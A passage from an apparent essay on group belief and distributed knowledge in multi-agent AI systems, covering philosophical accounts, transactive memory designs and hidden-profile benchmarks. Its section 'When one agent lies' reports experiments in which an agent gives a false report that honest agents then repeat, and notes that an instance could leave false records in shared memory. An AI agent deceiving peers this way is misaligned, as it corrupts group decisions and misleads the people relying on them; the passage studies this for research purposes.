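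A better reply is that groups form many of their views in ways that leave little room for choice. A weather bureau may combine its instruments' readings by a fixed formula, which can yield a forecast of rain even when the staff badly want sunshine. They could change the forecast by tampering with the instruments, but people can influence their own beliefs in similarly indirect ways. Gilbert and Pilchman mention a husband who turns away at parties so that he won't see his wife flirting.

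The rejectionists' argument is strong against Gilbert's account but doesn't show that groups never have beliefs. It is weak against summative accounts, as Broncano-Berrocal points out, because if members can't choose what they believe, a group whose belief consists of theirs can't either. It is also weak against functionalism, which counts a state as a belief only if it responds to evidence.

L. Jonathan Cohen had a different reason for doubting that organisations believe things. He defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and organisations have no feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman report a counterexample from Leslie Stevenson, in which someone feels that their spouse is in the house while knowing that the spouse is dead. This shows that such a feeling is not enough for belief, but a defender of group belief needs to show that someone could believe a claim without any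 disposition to feel that it is true.

### Group belief as shorthand

Cohen, much like Quinton, took "the nation believes it" to be a figure of speech meaning that most of the nation's members or official representatives believe it. On this view, the statement can be true even though there is no group mind, just as "the kettle is boiling" can be true although only the water boils.

The view is economical, but the shorthand often stands for something other than members' beliefs. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, Pettigrew describes a university that pays women less and promotes them less often, although few of its staff believe women's work is worth less. Someone who says the university believes this is not summarising the staff's opinions, so the shorthand would have to stand for pay scales, promotion rules and habits as well. The view is then hard to distinguish from functionalism,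 except that a functionalist would call the result a belief.

Treating the phrase as shorthand is still useful for systems of AI agents, because it prompts the listener to ask what the phrase stands for. "The parts supplier thinks batch 40 is safe" might mean that the sales agent has told a customer so, that all three agents would say so if asked, or that the firm's software will let the batch ship. If the batch turns out to be dangerous, each of these needs a different correction.

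### Whether language models have beliefs

Summative accounts assume that a group's members have beliefs. If language models have none, then on these accounts a system made up only of their instances has no group beliefs.

The main reason to ascribe beliefs to models is how they use information. An agent that has read a test report showing that valve V fails above 80 °C can explain this in different words, conclude that a batch with that valve is unsafe at 90 °C, and order a different valve. An observer who supposes that the agent believes the report can predict all of this behavior. This is good evidence of belief in the minimal functional sense.

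One reason for doubt is that a model learns from text by people who disagree with each other. It can write as an astrologer or as an astronomer, so its answer may reflect what such a person would say rather than any view of its own. The role labels in the experiment by Savcisens and colleagues partly support this doubt, since a label such as "chemist" could change how an agent revised its answer without adding any information about the drug. But overall consensus depended much more on the weights, so something in them seems to shape the answers regardless of role.

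A model may label a claim correct and then make plans that don't take it into account. The evidence that an agent believes a claim is much better if the agent gives the same answer in different roles and when the question is reworded, draws further conclusions from the claim, and acts on them.

It also matters whether the supposed believer is the model or a running instance of it. A model that can argue either side of a question may have no view on it, while an instance working on a task with a test report in its context may treat the report as true for as long as it runs. But this could be acceptance rather than belief, since instances often reason from whatever they are instructed to assume. One way to tell is to keep the instructions the same and add strong evidence against the report. If the instance stops relying on the report, its attitude is more like belief. If it keeps using the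 report while pointing out that it is probably false, it has accepted the report without believing it.

Tests like these will not satisfy philosophers who think that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to make a conscious judgement with the same content. Whether a language model can be conscious is a separate, unsettled question that good performance on tasks does not answer. Anyone who denies for this reason that models have beliefs should also deny that companies do, unless they think companies are conscious. Others may doubt that a model's states are about anything except through the people whose words it learned from, a doubt that also arose for the records in a shared memory.

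### What survives if models believe nothing

If models have no beliefs, then on any summative account, a system made up only of AI agents has none either. In a firm with two human employees and fifty agents, only the two people's beliefs would count, even if they had no idea what the agents were doing.

Gilbert's account lets members commit themselves to a claim that none of them believes, but it requires them to know that the others are ready to commit themselves too. On the traditional analysis, knowledge requires belief, so the account fails if AI agents have no beliefs. De Ridder's version would then fail more plainly, since it requires each operative member to believe that the group's procedure is reliable. Rejectionists could avoid the problem by saying that a system of agents accepts claims, provided that reasoning from a claim under instructions is enough for acceptance.

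Even if individual models have no beliefs, a functionalist can still hold that a group of them does, because a whole can have beliefs that its parts lack. A person can believe that it is raining, though no single brain cell does. Whether this reply works depends on why someone doubts that models have beliefs. If the reason is that their answers change with the role or the wording, a system that checks its records before every answer may be more consistent than any of its agents, and may have beliefs when they don't. If the reason is that models are not conscious, connecting several of them to a database is unlikely to remove the doubt.

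Distributed knowledge still works as a measure of information whatever we conclude about belief, because it requires only that each agent's information rule out some possibilities. In this sense, "knowledge" is a technical term that doesn't imply the agents believe anything.

### Pettigrew's case for pluralism

Pluralists about group belief think there are several kinds, which different accounts describe, while monists think there is only one. Pettigrew defends pluralism by pointing out that people ascribe beliefs to groups for several purposes, and that no single account suits them all. Philosophers already treat probability this way, distinguishing the chance that it will rain from a forecaster's confidence that it will, and both from how strongly the evidence supports rain.

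A summary of Russian opinion in 1916 should report what most Russians thought. A university's rules and past decisions are a better guide to whom it will promote than what most of its members think. Someone who wants to blame a company may need either kind of information, depending on the penalty. Pettigrew points out that a fine makes shareholders poorer, so they put pressure on the board. A fine therefore makes sense when most of the board believed what the company denied. Requiring new procedures makes more sense when the belief came from the way the company reports and combines findings.

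Relying on a group is different again, because an accurate summary of its members' opinions can be a poor guide to the truth. Goldman gives the example of a weather bureau with five forecasters who predict independently. Two are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. If the two better forecasters expect rain and the other three do not, most of the forecasters think it will stay dry, but anyone going out should take an umbrella. Goldman calculates that the majority would be right 87.7 per cent of the time and the best weighted vote 92.7 per cent. With these numbers, the best weighted vote follows the two better forecasters when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't.

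### The monist's reply

A monist can ask why all of these states count as beliefs. Broncano-Berrocal raises this problem for pluralists who use a summative account for loose groups, such as crowds, and a non-summative one for organised groups, such as boards. If a crowd's view has to respond to evidence and a board's does not, it seems clearer to say that the crowd has a belief and the board has an acceptance. Pluralists who sort beliefs by type of group also need an agreed way to sort groups, and philosophers don't have one. AI systems would be especially hard to sort, because the same agents may work separately in the morning and vote as a panel in the afternoon.

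Broncano-Berrocal's pluralism avoids these problems by defining every kind of group belief in terms of members' beliefs. A dominant belief is held by a significant percentage of all members, and an operative belief by a significant percentage of operative members. An authorised belief is held by enough of the members whose opinions decide the group's position. Suppose most of Facebook's directors and major shareholders think that remote work is less efficient, but Mark Zuckerberg, whose opinion decides the matter, thinks it isn't. Facebook then has an operative belief that remote work is less efficient, but not an authorised one.

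This gives the different kinds something in common, but it leaves out the university, where few members have the belief that would explain the group's behaviour. Aguisoul tries to bring structured groups such as committees and governments back under a single account, arguing that in the cases non-summativists rely on, the group does have a belief, namely the majority's belief. That would help the monist with committees, but not with a university or a piece of software whose effects no majority has in mind.

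Monists may also worry that important questions will have no definite answer. For example, if a company believed a claim in one sense but not in another, it may be unclear whether it lied when it denied the claim. Pettigrew answers that people usually settle the important question first and then use their answer to test a concept. They decide whether someone who accidentally poisoned another person is innocent by looking at her evidence and reasoning, and only then check a theory of justification against that verdict. This is reasonable when people already have a firm verdict. They have fewer firm verdicts about systems of AI agents, so they must rely more on their concept of group belief to answer such questions.

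### Choosing whichever sense suits

Pluralism also makes it easier to mislead people. When the customer complains about batch 40, the parts supplier can say that it honestly believed the batch was safe, meaning that the sales agent did. When another customer asks how well it understands its products, it can say that it knows what temperatures its valves can stand, meaning that the test results are on file. Each statement may be true in some sense, but people who hear both will naturally picture one firm with one view of its valves. The firm then gets credit for having the test results without being held responsible for ignoring them.

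Speakers can avoid this by saying which sense they mean. "Our sales agent believed it was safe, and our records showed that it wasn't" leaves the supplier much less room for evasion. They should also keep to that sense throughout an argument. The sales agent's belief may show that the agent did not lie, but it doesn't show that the firm took reasonable care with its records. When the question is who is to blame, the people asking it should choose the sense, since the firm has an interest in the answer.

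### Evidence for one kind or several

Philosophers often test accounts of group belief by asking what people would say about imagined cases, but Broncano-Berrocal shows that the answers are unstable. In one of Gilbert's examples, every member of a tribe privately believes that the north is the region of destruction but is afraid to say so, and it sounds wrong to say that the tribe believes it. In his own example, every member of a board privately finds the chief executive obnoxious but hides it, and it sounds fine to say that the board finds him obnoxious. A pluralist could reply that the two cases bring to mind different senses of "believe", while a monist could reply that one of the reactions is mistaken.

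Real disagreements may be more revealing. Suppose two people argue about what Facebook believes, and then both learn exactly what Zuckerberg, the directors and the employees think. If they stop arguing and agree that each was right in a way, they were probably using different senses of "believes". If they keep arguing about what Facebook really believes, that is some evidence for a single sense, though they may now be arguing about how people ought to use the word. Broncano-Berrocal suggests that people can have this kind of argument about whether 52 per cent of voters is enough to make "Brits believe the UK should leave the European Union" true.

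With AI agents, an operator can test whether the supposed kinds of belief vary independently in practice. For a few hundred questions, the operator could record what most instances answer privately, what they agree on when they vote, and what the system does, and then change one thing at a time. If retraining the model changed the private answers but not which batches the firm ships, and changing how the software searches the records changed the shipments but not the private answers, a single measure of belief would miss an important difference. If one measure predicted the votes, the actions and the effects of every change as well as all the measures together, there would be little reason to distinguish several kinds of belief in that system.

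## Shared memory and knowing who knows what

The parts supplier's store held both valve records when its sales agent gave the wrong answer, so storing a fact is not enough to know it. Bird's accessibility condition and the four questions for a shared memory both require more than storage. Similarly, a woman who keeps her dentist's number in an address book might say that she doesn't know the number but can look it up. She can look it up only because she remembers writing it down and where she keeps the book. If she forgot both, having the number in the book wouldn't help her.

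Psychologists use the term "metamemory" for a person's memory of what they have stored and where. Groups can have something like it, and it strongly affects whether they can use what they have stored.

### Wegner's transactive memory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed a theory of group memory in the 1980s. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) quotes his description of a transactive memory system as "a combination of individual minds and the communication among them". A person's memory encodes information when it arrives, stores it and later retrieves it. Wegner thought that groups do the same, with the work spread over several people.

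One partner in a couple might look after the car. When a garage phones to say that the brakes need replacing by June, the other partner answers and passes the message on. This is encoding, and it depends on both partners having learned who deals with what. The partner who looks after the car then stores the date, while the other stores only who deals with the car. In May, the other partner is planning a long drive and retrieves the date by asking. Wegner called the knowledge that makes this possible a directory of "who knows what".

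The arrangement saves effort, since neither partner has to remember everything. It also makes them depend on each other. If the partner who deals with the car moves out, the other loses access to the date, and their directory still points to someone who is no longer there.

Researchers can't directly observe people's mental directories of who knows what, so they look for three behaviours associated with them: members specialise in different things, trust what the others say about their specialities, and divide up tasks with little difficulty.

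### Groups trained together or apart

*Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (Liang, Moreland and Argote, 1995) reports an experiment in which people learned to assemble a transistor radio, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, those who had trained in groups returned to the same groups, and those who had trained alone joined new groups of three. Each group first recalled the assembly procedure and then built a radio. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

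The researchers also examined videotapes of the groups at work, looking for signs that members specialised in remembering different parts of the task, trusted each other's knowledge and coordinated smoothly. Groups that had trained together showed more of all three, and once the researchers accounted for these differences, the type of training no longer made much difference to performance.

People who train together also get used to talking to each other, which could have helped even without a directory. Moreland and Myaskovsky tested this in a 2000 follow-up. They trained some people alone and then gave them written information about what the other members of their new group were good at. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, so most of the benefit of training together seems to have come from knowing who was good at what.

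This is encouraging for AI agents, because an operator can put a written directory of who knows what in their instructions. Otherwise, they may have no directory at all. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work and found that the users learned what the AI was good for, but the AI recognised their expertise only temporarily. A new instance doesn't have the context in which an earlier one learned who knows what, so the directory has to be stored outside that context.

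### LLMA-Mem and the size of a team

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, built such a directory into LLMA-Mem, a memory system for teams of language-model agents. It has three stores:

- The episodic store keeps a record of each past task, with what the agents did, how it turned out and what lessons they drew.
- The procedural store keeps general methods. After every few tasks, the system groups episodes with similar lessons, and where at least two in a group succeeded it writes a method based on the successes. It also counts how often each method later works.
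- The transactive store keeps a profile of each agent, including its specialities, its success rate and whom it has worked with, and a list of which teams suit which tasks. The system consults this store when it divides up a task.

An agent with a new task first looks for a relevant method and, if it finds none, turns to past episodes. The system ranks the results by similarity to the task and by past success.

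Wu and colleagues tested LLMA-Mem with four models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. They scored the agents' results and communication out of 100, and averaged the scores to reflect the whole sequence of tasks. Teams with LLMA-Mem scored higher than the same teams without memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, by 0.27 to 5.92 points. In the twelfth they scored slightly lower, although Wu and colleagues claim a gain in every setting in their introduction.

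They also varied the number of agents, on 16 research tasks. All the teams in this test used LLMA-Mem.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.78 | 58.96 | 62.57 | 62.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.01 | 54.48 | 57.76 | 58.79 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.59 | 34.47 | 43.27 | 55.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.22 | 59.21 | 58.45 | 60.98 |

Seven agents scored higher than one with every model, but with three of the models, one increase in team size lowered the score slightly. Larger teams also cost much more to run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a team of seven processed more than six times as much text per task as a single agent. Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller team can outperform a larger one when its memory makes better use of experience. Smaller teams did sometimes score higher, but the researchers didn't compare good and bad memory at each team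 size, so the results don't establish that memory is the reason. The drops in score were at most 1.12 points and could also be chance, since there were only 16 tasks.

Wu and colleagues also tested sharing more directly, using one model on coding tasks to compare a private memory for each agent, a single shared memory and a mixture of the two. Private memories scored 49.43, the shared memory 48.62 and the mixture 46.92. They suggest that an agent that checks code can be misled by the experience of one that writes it. The differences are small, but they fit Wegner's view that a group does well because its members remember different things. Pooling all memories can weaken that specialisation.

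### CoThinker's summary

A shared memory can also be a short text that changes as the agents work. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one in CoThinker, a system in which, by default, six agents work on the same problem for three rounds. After each round, a language model writes a new summary from the old one and the agents' latest answers. The summary has to include what each agent has contributed, what the group has established and what remains open or disputed. In the next round, every agent gets the summary, its own last answer and the answers of three others.

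With the summary, agents don't have to read everything the others have written. It also includes a small directory. One sample entry credits an agent with finding three inconsistencies in the data, so anyone with a question about them knows whose work to check.

The summary had mixed effects on results. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised Qwen3-30B's score from 76.41 to 81.87 but lowered GPT-5-Nano's from 62.36 to 55.97 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 58.37 to 57.15. Shang and colleagues found that the two GPT models often refused to set out their intermediate steps, so there was little to summarize.

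CoThinker can also lose information permanently when it updates its summary. Suppose an agent points out in the first round that one column of figures is in pounds and the rest are in euros. If the summary leaves this out and no agent repeats it in the second round, the next summary can't restore it, because the model writing that summary receives only the old summary and the latest answers. The difference in currency was distributed knowledge among the agents after the first round but may no longer be by the third.

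Shang and colleagues don't measure how often this happens, but there is evidence from other systems. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents learn through memory, describes research in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a memory, making it more useful at first and then less useful. Systems that simply kept the original records remained competitive. Compression also tends to remove details that show where a claim applies, such as when something happened and who was involved. "Valve V failed at 82 °C in a test of twelve valves from the March delivery" might become "valve V is sensitive to heat", which is true, but a sales agent couldn't use it to judge whether 75 °C is safe. The survey therefore recommends linking every summary to the records behind it.

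### A common store or a directory

Many systems that share memory have no directory of which agent knows what, even when their designers borrow Wegner's term "transactive memory". *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a store to which agents add records of tasks they have completed. When another agent requests help, a program compares that agent's task, last few steps and current observation with the stored records. The program then returns the next five steps that an earlier agent took from a similar position.

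On simulated household tasks, this raised the average success rate across 34 models from 47 to 55 per cent, and to 64 per cent when a second program re-ranked the results by how much they were likely to help. On tasks that involved using websites, the rate rose only from 18 to 20 per cent, and re-ranking did not raise it further. An agent can use this store without knowing that any other agent exists. The re-ranking program comes closest to a directory, because it takes into account the standard test scores of the agent behind each record.

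In a true transactive system, agents know where to ask. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a design closer to this, in which each employee of a company has an AI assistant with its own private memory. For example, Alice asks her assistant for help with a login problem. Her assistant queries Bob's, which finds the reasoning Bob recorded when he solved the same problem three months earlier and sends it back with his name on it. A central server helps direct queries but stores none of the knowledge. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not measured whether it helps a company.

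Other designs in the survey either share memory or divide it among agents. G-Memory is a common store that keeps past conversations between agents, and the lessons drawn from them, in a linked structure. LegoMem gives one memory to the agent that divides up the work and others to the agents that carry it out, which creates specialists but not necessarily a directory of who knows what. A group of 16 robots pools its experience to train one model, which every robot then runs. No robot has to ask another for what the model has learned, but it becomes much harder to trace where that information came from or to delete it.

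LLMA-Mem's profiles record which agents are good at which kinds of task, which is useful when the agents run on different models. Copies of one model have much the same abilities and differ mainly in what they have read, so their directory needs entries such as "the testing agent has the temperature results". Such an entry becomes useless when that instance shuts down, unless it points to a file or to a role that a new instance will take over.

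A directory of this kind could have saved the parts supplier without any shared store. The sales agent could have asked the ordering agent which valve batch 40 uses, and then the testing agent how much heat that valve can stand. But the sales agent would first have had to realise that it didn't know the answer, and a directory doesn't ensure that.

### One fact from test to answer

The fact that valve V fails above 80 °C can get lost in several places between the testing agent and a customer.

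The testing agent may never write it down. Agents can't record everything, and it is often hard to tell in advance what will matter. The survey describes a system that learns to save a step only if it will help other agents, but a valve's temperature limit may help nobody until a customer asks about it months later. Some stores leave out whole classes of information. Kim and colleagues' store keeps only successful attempts, so an agent can't learn from it that a method has already failed for ten others.

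An agent may record a fact without its source. The entry "valve V fails above 80 °C" looks the same whether it came from a laboratory test, a supplier's brochure or another agent's guess. Later agents may repeat a guess in their own records until it appears to have wide support. Even if the entry came from a test, nobody can check how many valves failed or whether they were the current model.

The sales agent may still not find the fact, even with both the fact and its source on file. The testing agent might have filed the result under the manufacturer's part number, while everyone else says "valve V". Sundaresan points out that teams that work apart for long enough come to use different words for the same thing, and proposes using language models to generate lists of synonyms that link those words. Searches can also fail because the store has grown, since every new entry competes with the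 old ones for a place in the results. Kim and colleagues tested their store at different sizes and found that success on the website tasks fell when the store was half full and recovered when it was complete. They suggest that the half-full store had enough records to return plausible but unhelpful ones, but too few to reliably include a good match.

The agent may also find a record that is out of date. Suppose the manufacturer has since fitted a better seal, and valve V can now stand 120 °C. Customers may still have batches with the old seal, so it is better to keep both results and record the period for which each holds, as some of the systems in the survey do. This may not be enough, because models can correctly state that a fact has changed and then answer from the old one.

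Finally, the agent may find a correct and current record and not trust it. Distrust is often sensible, and the people Meske and colleagues interviewed felt they had to check facts from an AI, though they tended to take a colleague's word. But an agent needs a good way to decide which records to doubt, and the general ability of whoever wrote them may be a poor guide. The testing agent, for example, might run on the weakest model in the firm and still be the only one that has seen the test. Test scores helped Kim and colleagues' re-ranking program somewhat in choosing records, but records from stronger models did not help other agents significantly more than records from weaker ones.

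These failures compound. Suppose agents write down 95 per cent of the facts that later matter, find 60 per cent of those when they need them, and properly use 90 per cent of what they find. About 51 per cent of the facts reach the customer. Writing down every fact would raise this to only 54 per cent, but finding 90 per cent of the records would raise it to 77 per cent. An operator who responds to every mistake by telling agents to record more may therefore gain little, and may even make the records harder to find.

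### A record that no agent would open

Suppose the test result is in the store, accurate and complete, but under a name that no agent would search for. It seems wrong to say the firm knows how much heat valve V can stand. We say a person has forgotten something when no question or reminder would bring it back, even if some trace remains in the brain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for records that survive but rank too low in searches for agents to see them. The firm's case is less serious than most human forgetting, since someone could correct the name in a minute without retesting the valve. That is a reason to say the firm could easily know the fact, and to blame it for not knowing, but the record has no effect on what the firm does until someone corrects the name.

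An operator can test the prediction that no agent would open a given record. The survey recommends comparing an agent that has its accumulated memory with one whose memory has been reset, while keeping the model, tools, task and amount of computation the same. To measure the effect of a single record, the operator can remove only that record. A third version of the test places the record directly in the agent's context, to show what the agent could do if it always found the record.

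Suppose the operator asks 100 questions that depend on the valve's temperature limit, worded as customers would word them. The agents answer 12 correctly with the record in the store, 10 with the record removed, presumably by luck, and 95 with the record in their context. The record could add 85 correct answers but adds only 2 when it is in the store, so the system gets about 2 per cent of the possible benefit. The system has the information and can use it but can't find it, so for the purpose of answering customers it doesn't know the valve's limit. If the agents answered 90 correctly with the record in the store, the system would get about 94 per cent of the benefit, and it would be natural to say that it knows the limit. If they answered only 15 correctly with the record in their context, the problem would lie in how they use the record, and better searching would not help.

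The test works only for facts that the model didn't learn in training, since agents that already knew the limit would answer well in all three versions. The choice of questions matters too. Engineers who ask about the valve by its part number might get the right answer every time, while customers who ask about batch 40 never do. The firm would then know the limit only when engineers ask, and an operator who tested only the engineers' questions would miss a failure that could hurt someone.

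## Whether agents can use what they jointly hold

The agents at the parts supplier might have given the customer the right answer if they had discussed the question first. But experiments with people and with language models show that groups often discuss a question without mentioning the facts that would settle it.

Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose between several options. All members know certain facts, which favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, which show the right option only when combined. The members therefore have distributed knowledge of the answer from the start, and the experimenter can measure how often groups reach it.

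People do badly at these tasks. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talked much more about shared facts than private ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Part of the reason may be that a shared fact has more people who could mention it. If each of four people has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows.

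### Choosing where to evacuate

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the design for AI agents. In one of its tasks, four agents play community leaders who must evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where the hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that a driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, but that a mudslide has blocked the trails and the school there lacks privacy. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

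Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by the driveway. No agent can work this out alone. An agent that knows about the fire, for example, doesn't know that the truck was heading for the tunnel.

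Li and colleagues gave this task and two others to groups of four people. Before discussion, 12.5 per cent of people chose correctly, and after a 15-minute chat 38.5 per cent did. When people had all the facts from the start, 60.4 per cent did. Agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, improved from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent through discussion, and scored 73.3 per cent when they had all the facts.

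### HiddenBench

The full benchmark, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from earlier studies of people, and used GPT-4.1 to generate the other 57. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80 per cent of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when each had only its own facts.

Across 15 models, agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, while a single agent given every fact was right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.1 per cent after discussion and 98.1 per cent when given every fact. Discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano. Models that were larger or that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

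The agents might have failed to mention their private facts, or mentioned them but failed to combine them. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed how agents communicated on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised the discussion each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchanged facts and objections, then voted | 80.0% | 72.7% |
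| Each agent's first message contained everything it knew | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models did very well once all the facts were in the discussion, so the main problem was that agents didn't mention them. In the exchange procedure, each agent spends two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, it summarises the strongest evidence and remaining uncertainty. The procedure works even if no one knows in advance which facts are private.

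Li and colleagues conclude that agents don't think about what others might know but haven't said. Agents in the better groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more, while those in the weaker groups agreed on a town before the private facts came up.

The instructions probably made this worse, because they didn't tell the agents that their information differed and asked for messages of only one or two sentences. People who work in different departments usually know that their colleagues have facts they lack. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 agents about the difference, accuracy on the three original tasks rose from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent. Asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent, well below the 73.3 per cent they reached with all the facts.

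Other remedies had mixed results. Telling one agent in four to argue against the rest raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. Twenty rounds of discussion gave worse results than fifteen. Groups of seven did far worse than groups of three, but they also had harder tasks, because each extra agent brought another fact the group needed.

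Even when a fact comes up, agents may give it the wrong weight. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, had models make a decision from notes on a discussion. The models gave extra weight to facts that the notes attributed to many agents, although those agents had the facts only because the researchers had given them to everyone. When the shared facts were misleading, removing the attributions raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points.

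Imel and colleagues also show that a rule for choosing which facts to keep can do well on HiddenBench without working well on other tasks. On HiddenBench, one small model was right 91 per cent of the time when its notes contained only the private facts, and 6 per cent of the time when they contained only the shared ones. A rule that keeps the facts that the fewest agents mentioned will therefore do well there. On a new set of tasks, where the misleading facts were sometimes the private ones, that rule did no better on average than keeping facts at random.

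Agents can also conclude too much. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that agents often accepted rumours that the true reports they saw did not support, and still accepted more than half after a majority vote or a review.

### When one agent lies

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents 120 stories in which characters move an object, and asked them where it ended up. In one story, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas moves it back to the pantry. Each agent plays one character and knows only what that character saw. Lucas knows he put the turnip in the pantry, but not whether anyone moved it after he left. No agent saw all three moves, but their combined observations show that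 the turnip is in the pantry.

Yan and colleagues ran every story with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. They counted four agents' votes, leaving out the agent that lies in the deceptive version. Before the agents communicated, no group had a majority for the right place, and more than 75 per cent of votes were "unknown". The agents then posted what they had seen on a shared board and discussed it for three rounds. When all the agents were honest, at least three of the four chose the right place afterwards in 72.5 per cent of runs. That is much higher than the average on HiddenBench, but it doesn't show that newer models are better at volunteering facts, because the rules required every agent to post its evidence.

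In the deceptive version, an agent that saw the last move gives a false report. Hannah, for example, claims that the turnip later went back into the bottle. Groups found the right location in only 14.2 per cent of these runs. In about half of the failures, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest no location won a majority.

Some of the undecided groups may have been reasoning well. Yan and colleagues designed the stories so that, once the false report is on the board, the agents' statements fit two accounts, one ending at the true location and the other at the false one. An agent that can't tell who is lying has good reason to answer "unknown". The groups that settled on the false location are harder to defend. By the end of the discussion, 70.7 per cent of the statements from agents that hadn't seen the last move endorsed the liar's location, and only 25.4 per cent endorsed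 the honest witness's.

With GPT-5.5, the researchers also tested what happens if the key agent leaves before the discussion. When it left without reporting, the remaining four still found the right place in 93 of the 120 stories. A second agent had also seen the last move, so the four still had distributed knowledge of the answer. When the key agent gave a false report before leaving, the number fell to 37, because honest agents kept repeating the report. An instance that writes a false record to a shared memory and then shuts down could have a similar effect.

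When three observers with no evidence of their own joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90 per cent. Majorities for the right location also fell, so the observers made groups more cautious but no better at finding it.

### Choosing the next move and when to stop

A program can also manage a discussion while it is happening. In Babu and colleagues' Consilience system, every agent reports after each message how likely it thinks each answer is. The program then scores the discussion, raising the score for confidence, agreement and new evidence, and lowering it for repetition, length and early confidence without new evidence.

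The program can challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or invite a quiet agent to share what it knows. It sends challenges and questions about disagreements to the agent whose views differ most from the group's, and requests for facts to the agent that has spoken least. Before committing to a move, the program tries out all the available ones. If its planned move scores worse than the best one by more than a set margin, it uses the best one instead.

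Some versions can also end the discussion by calling a vote. The version with fixed rules allows a vote only after a minimum number of rounds, and only if one answer is well ahead, the agents mostly agree, and they haven't agreed too early.

On HiddenBench, average accuracy across 12 models was 83 per cent under the fixed rules and 26 per cent when agents simply took turns. The fixed rules also did 13 percentage points better than giving agents every fact without any discussion. The option to stop early mattered less. When a language model chose the moves, average accuracy on HiddenBench was 80 per cent with or without that option, though on a set of travel-planning tasks the option raised accuracy from 61.5 to 66.8 per cent.

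It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right move. When Babu and colleagues chose at random among the moves within the margin, accuracy stayed high. Much of the benefit may come from repeatedly asking agents for facts they haven't shared. Li and colleagues' exchange procedure also does this, without trying several moves before each message. Consilience's statistical guarantee covers only how far a planned move falls short of the best one on the program's own score, not whether the group's answer is right.

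### Predicting a group's answer from one agent

A group's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) used measurements on a single agent to try to predict what groups of 32 agents would conclude. The groups judged claims about climate change over eight rounds. Each agent read messages from only some of the other 31, a limit Fukushima calls the agent's message capacity.

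The measurements came from 31,824 questions to a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which judged claims after reading different mixtures of messages. A simple formula described its answers well. If an agent reads c messages for the correct side and w for the wrong side, the logarithm of the odds that it answers correctly is roughly

h + (ac − bw) / (1 + 0.9(c + w)).

Here h is how far the agent leans towards the correct answer before it reads anything, and a and b are the weights it gives to messages on each side. Because of the division, each message counts for less when there are more messages.

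Fukushima predicted from these measurements that a group would not settle on the wrong answer if its members read fewer than 6.4 of the other agents on average. In 1,414 runs, however, the correct side won less than half the time from every starting point, and only 28 to 45 per cent of the time even when 24 of the 32 agents started out correct. The prediction failed because Fukushima had averaged h over a different set of claims. With each claim's own value of h, the same weights reproduced the results. For a second small model, Qwen3 8B, predictions from a single agent matched what groups did in 15 of 16 conditions.

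Groups of Llama agents tended to agree with whatever a claim stated. They accepted false claims about the climate, and when Fukushima negated those claims, making them true, the groups accepted the new versions too. Tests of single agents running on a much larger model did not detect this bias, but Fukushima did not test groups of those agents.

These agents had no private facts to pool, so the experiment isn't a test of hidden profiles. But it suggests a way to check whether a group's answer reflects its evidence. An operator can ask one copy of a group whether batch 40 is safe at 90 °C and another copy whether it is unsafe. If both say yes, the wording has probably influenced the answers, and neither answer is good evidence of what the group believes.

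### Whether the group knew

Suppose the four community leaders finish their discussion, all vote for East Town and announce this as their group decision. They had distributed knowledge that North Hill was the right choice, but it is doubtful that the group knew it.

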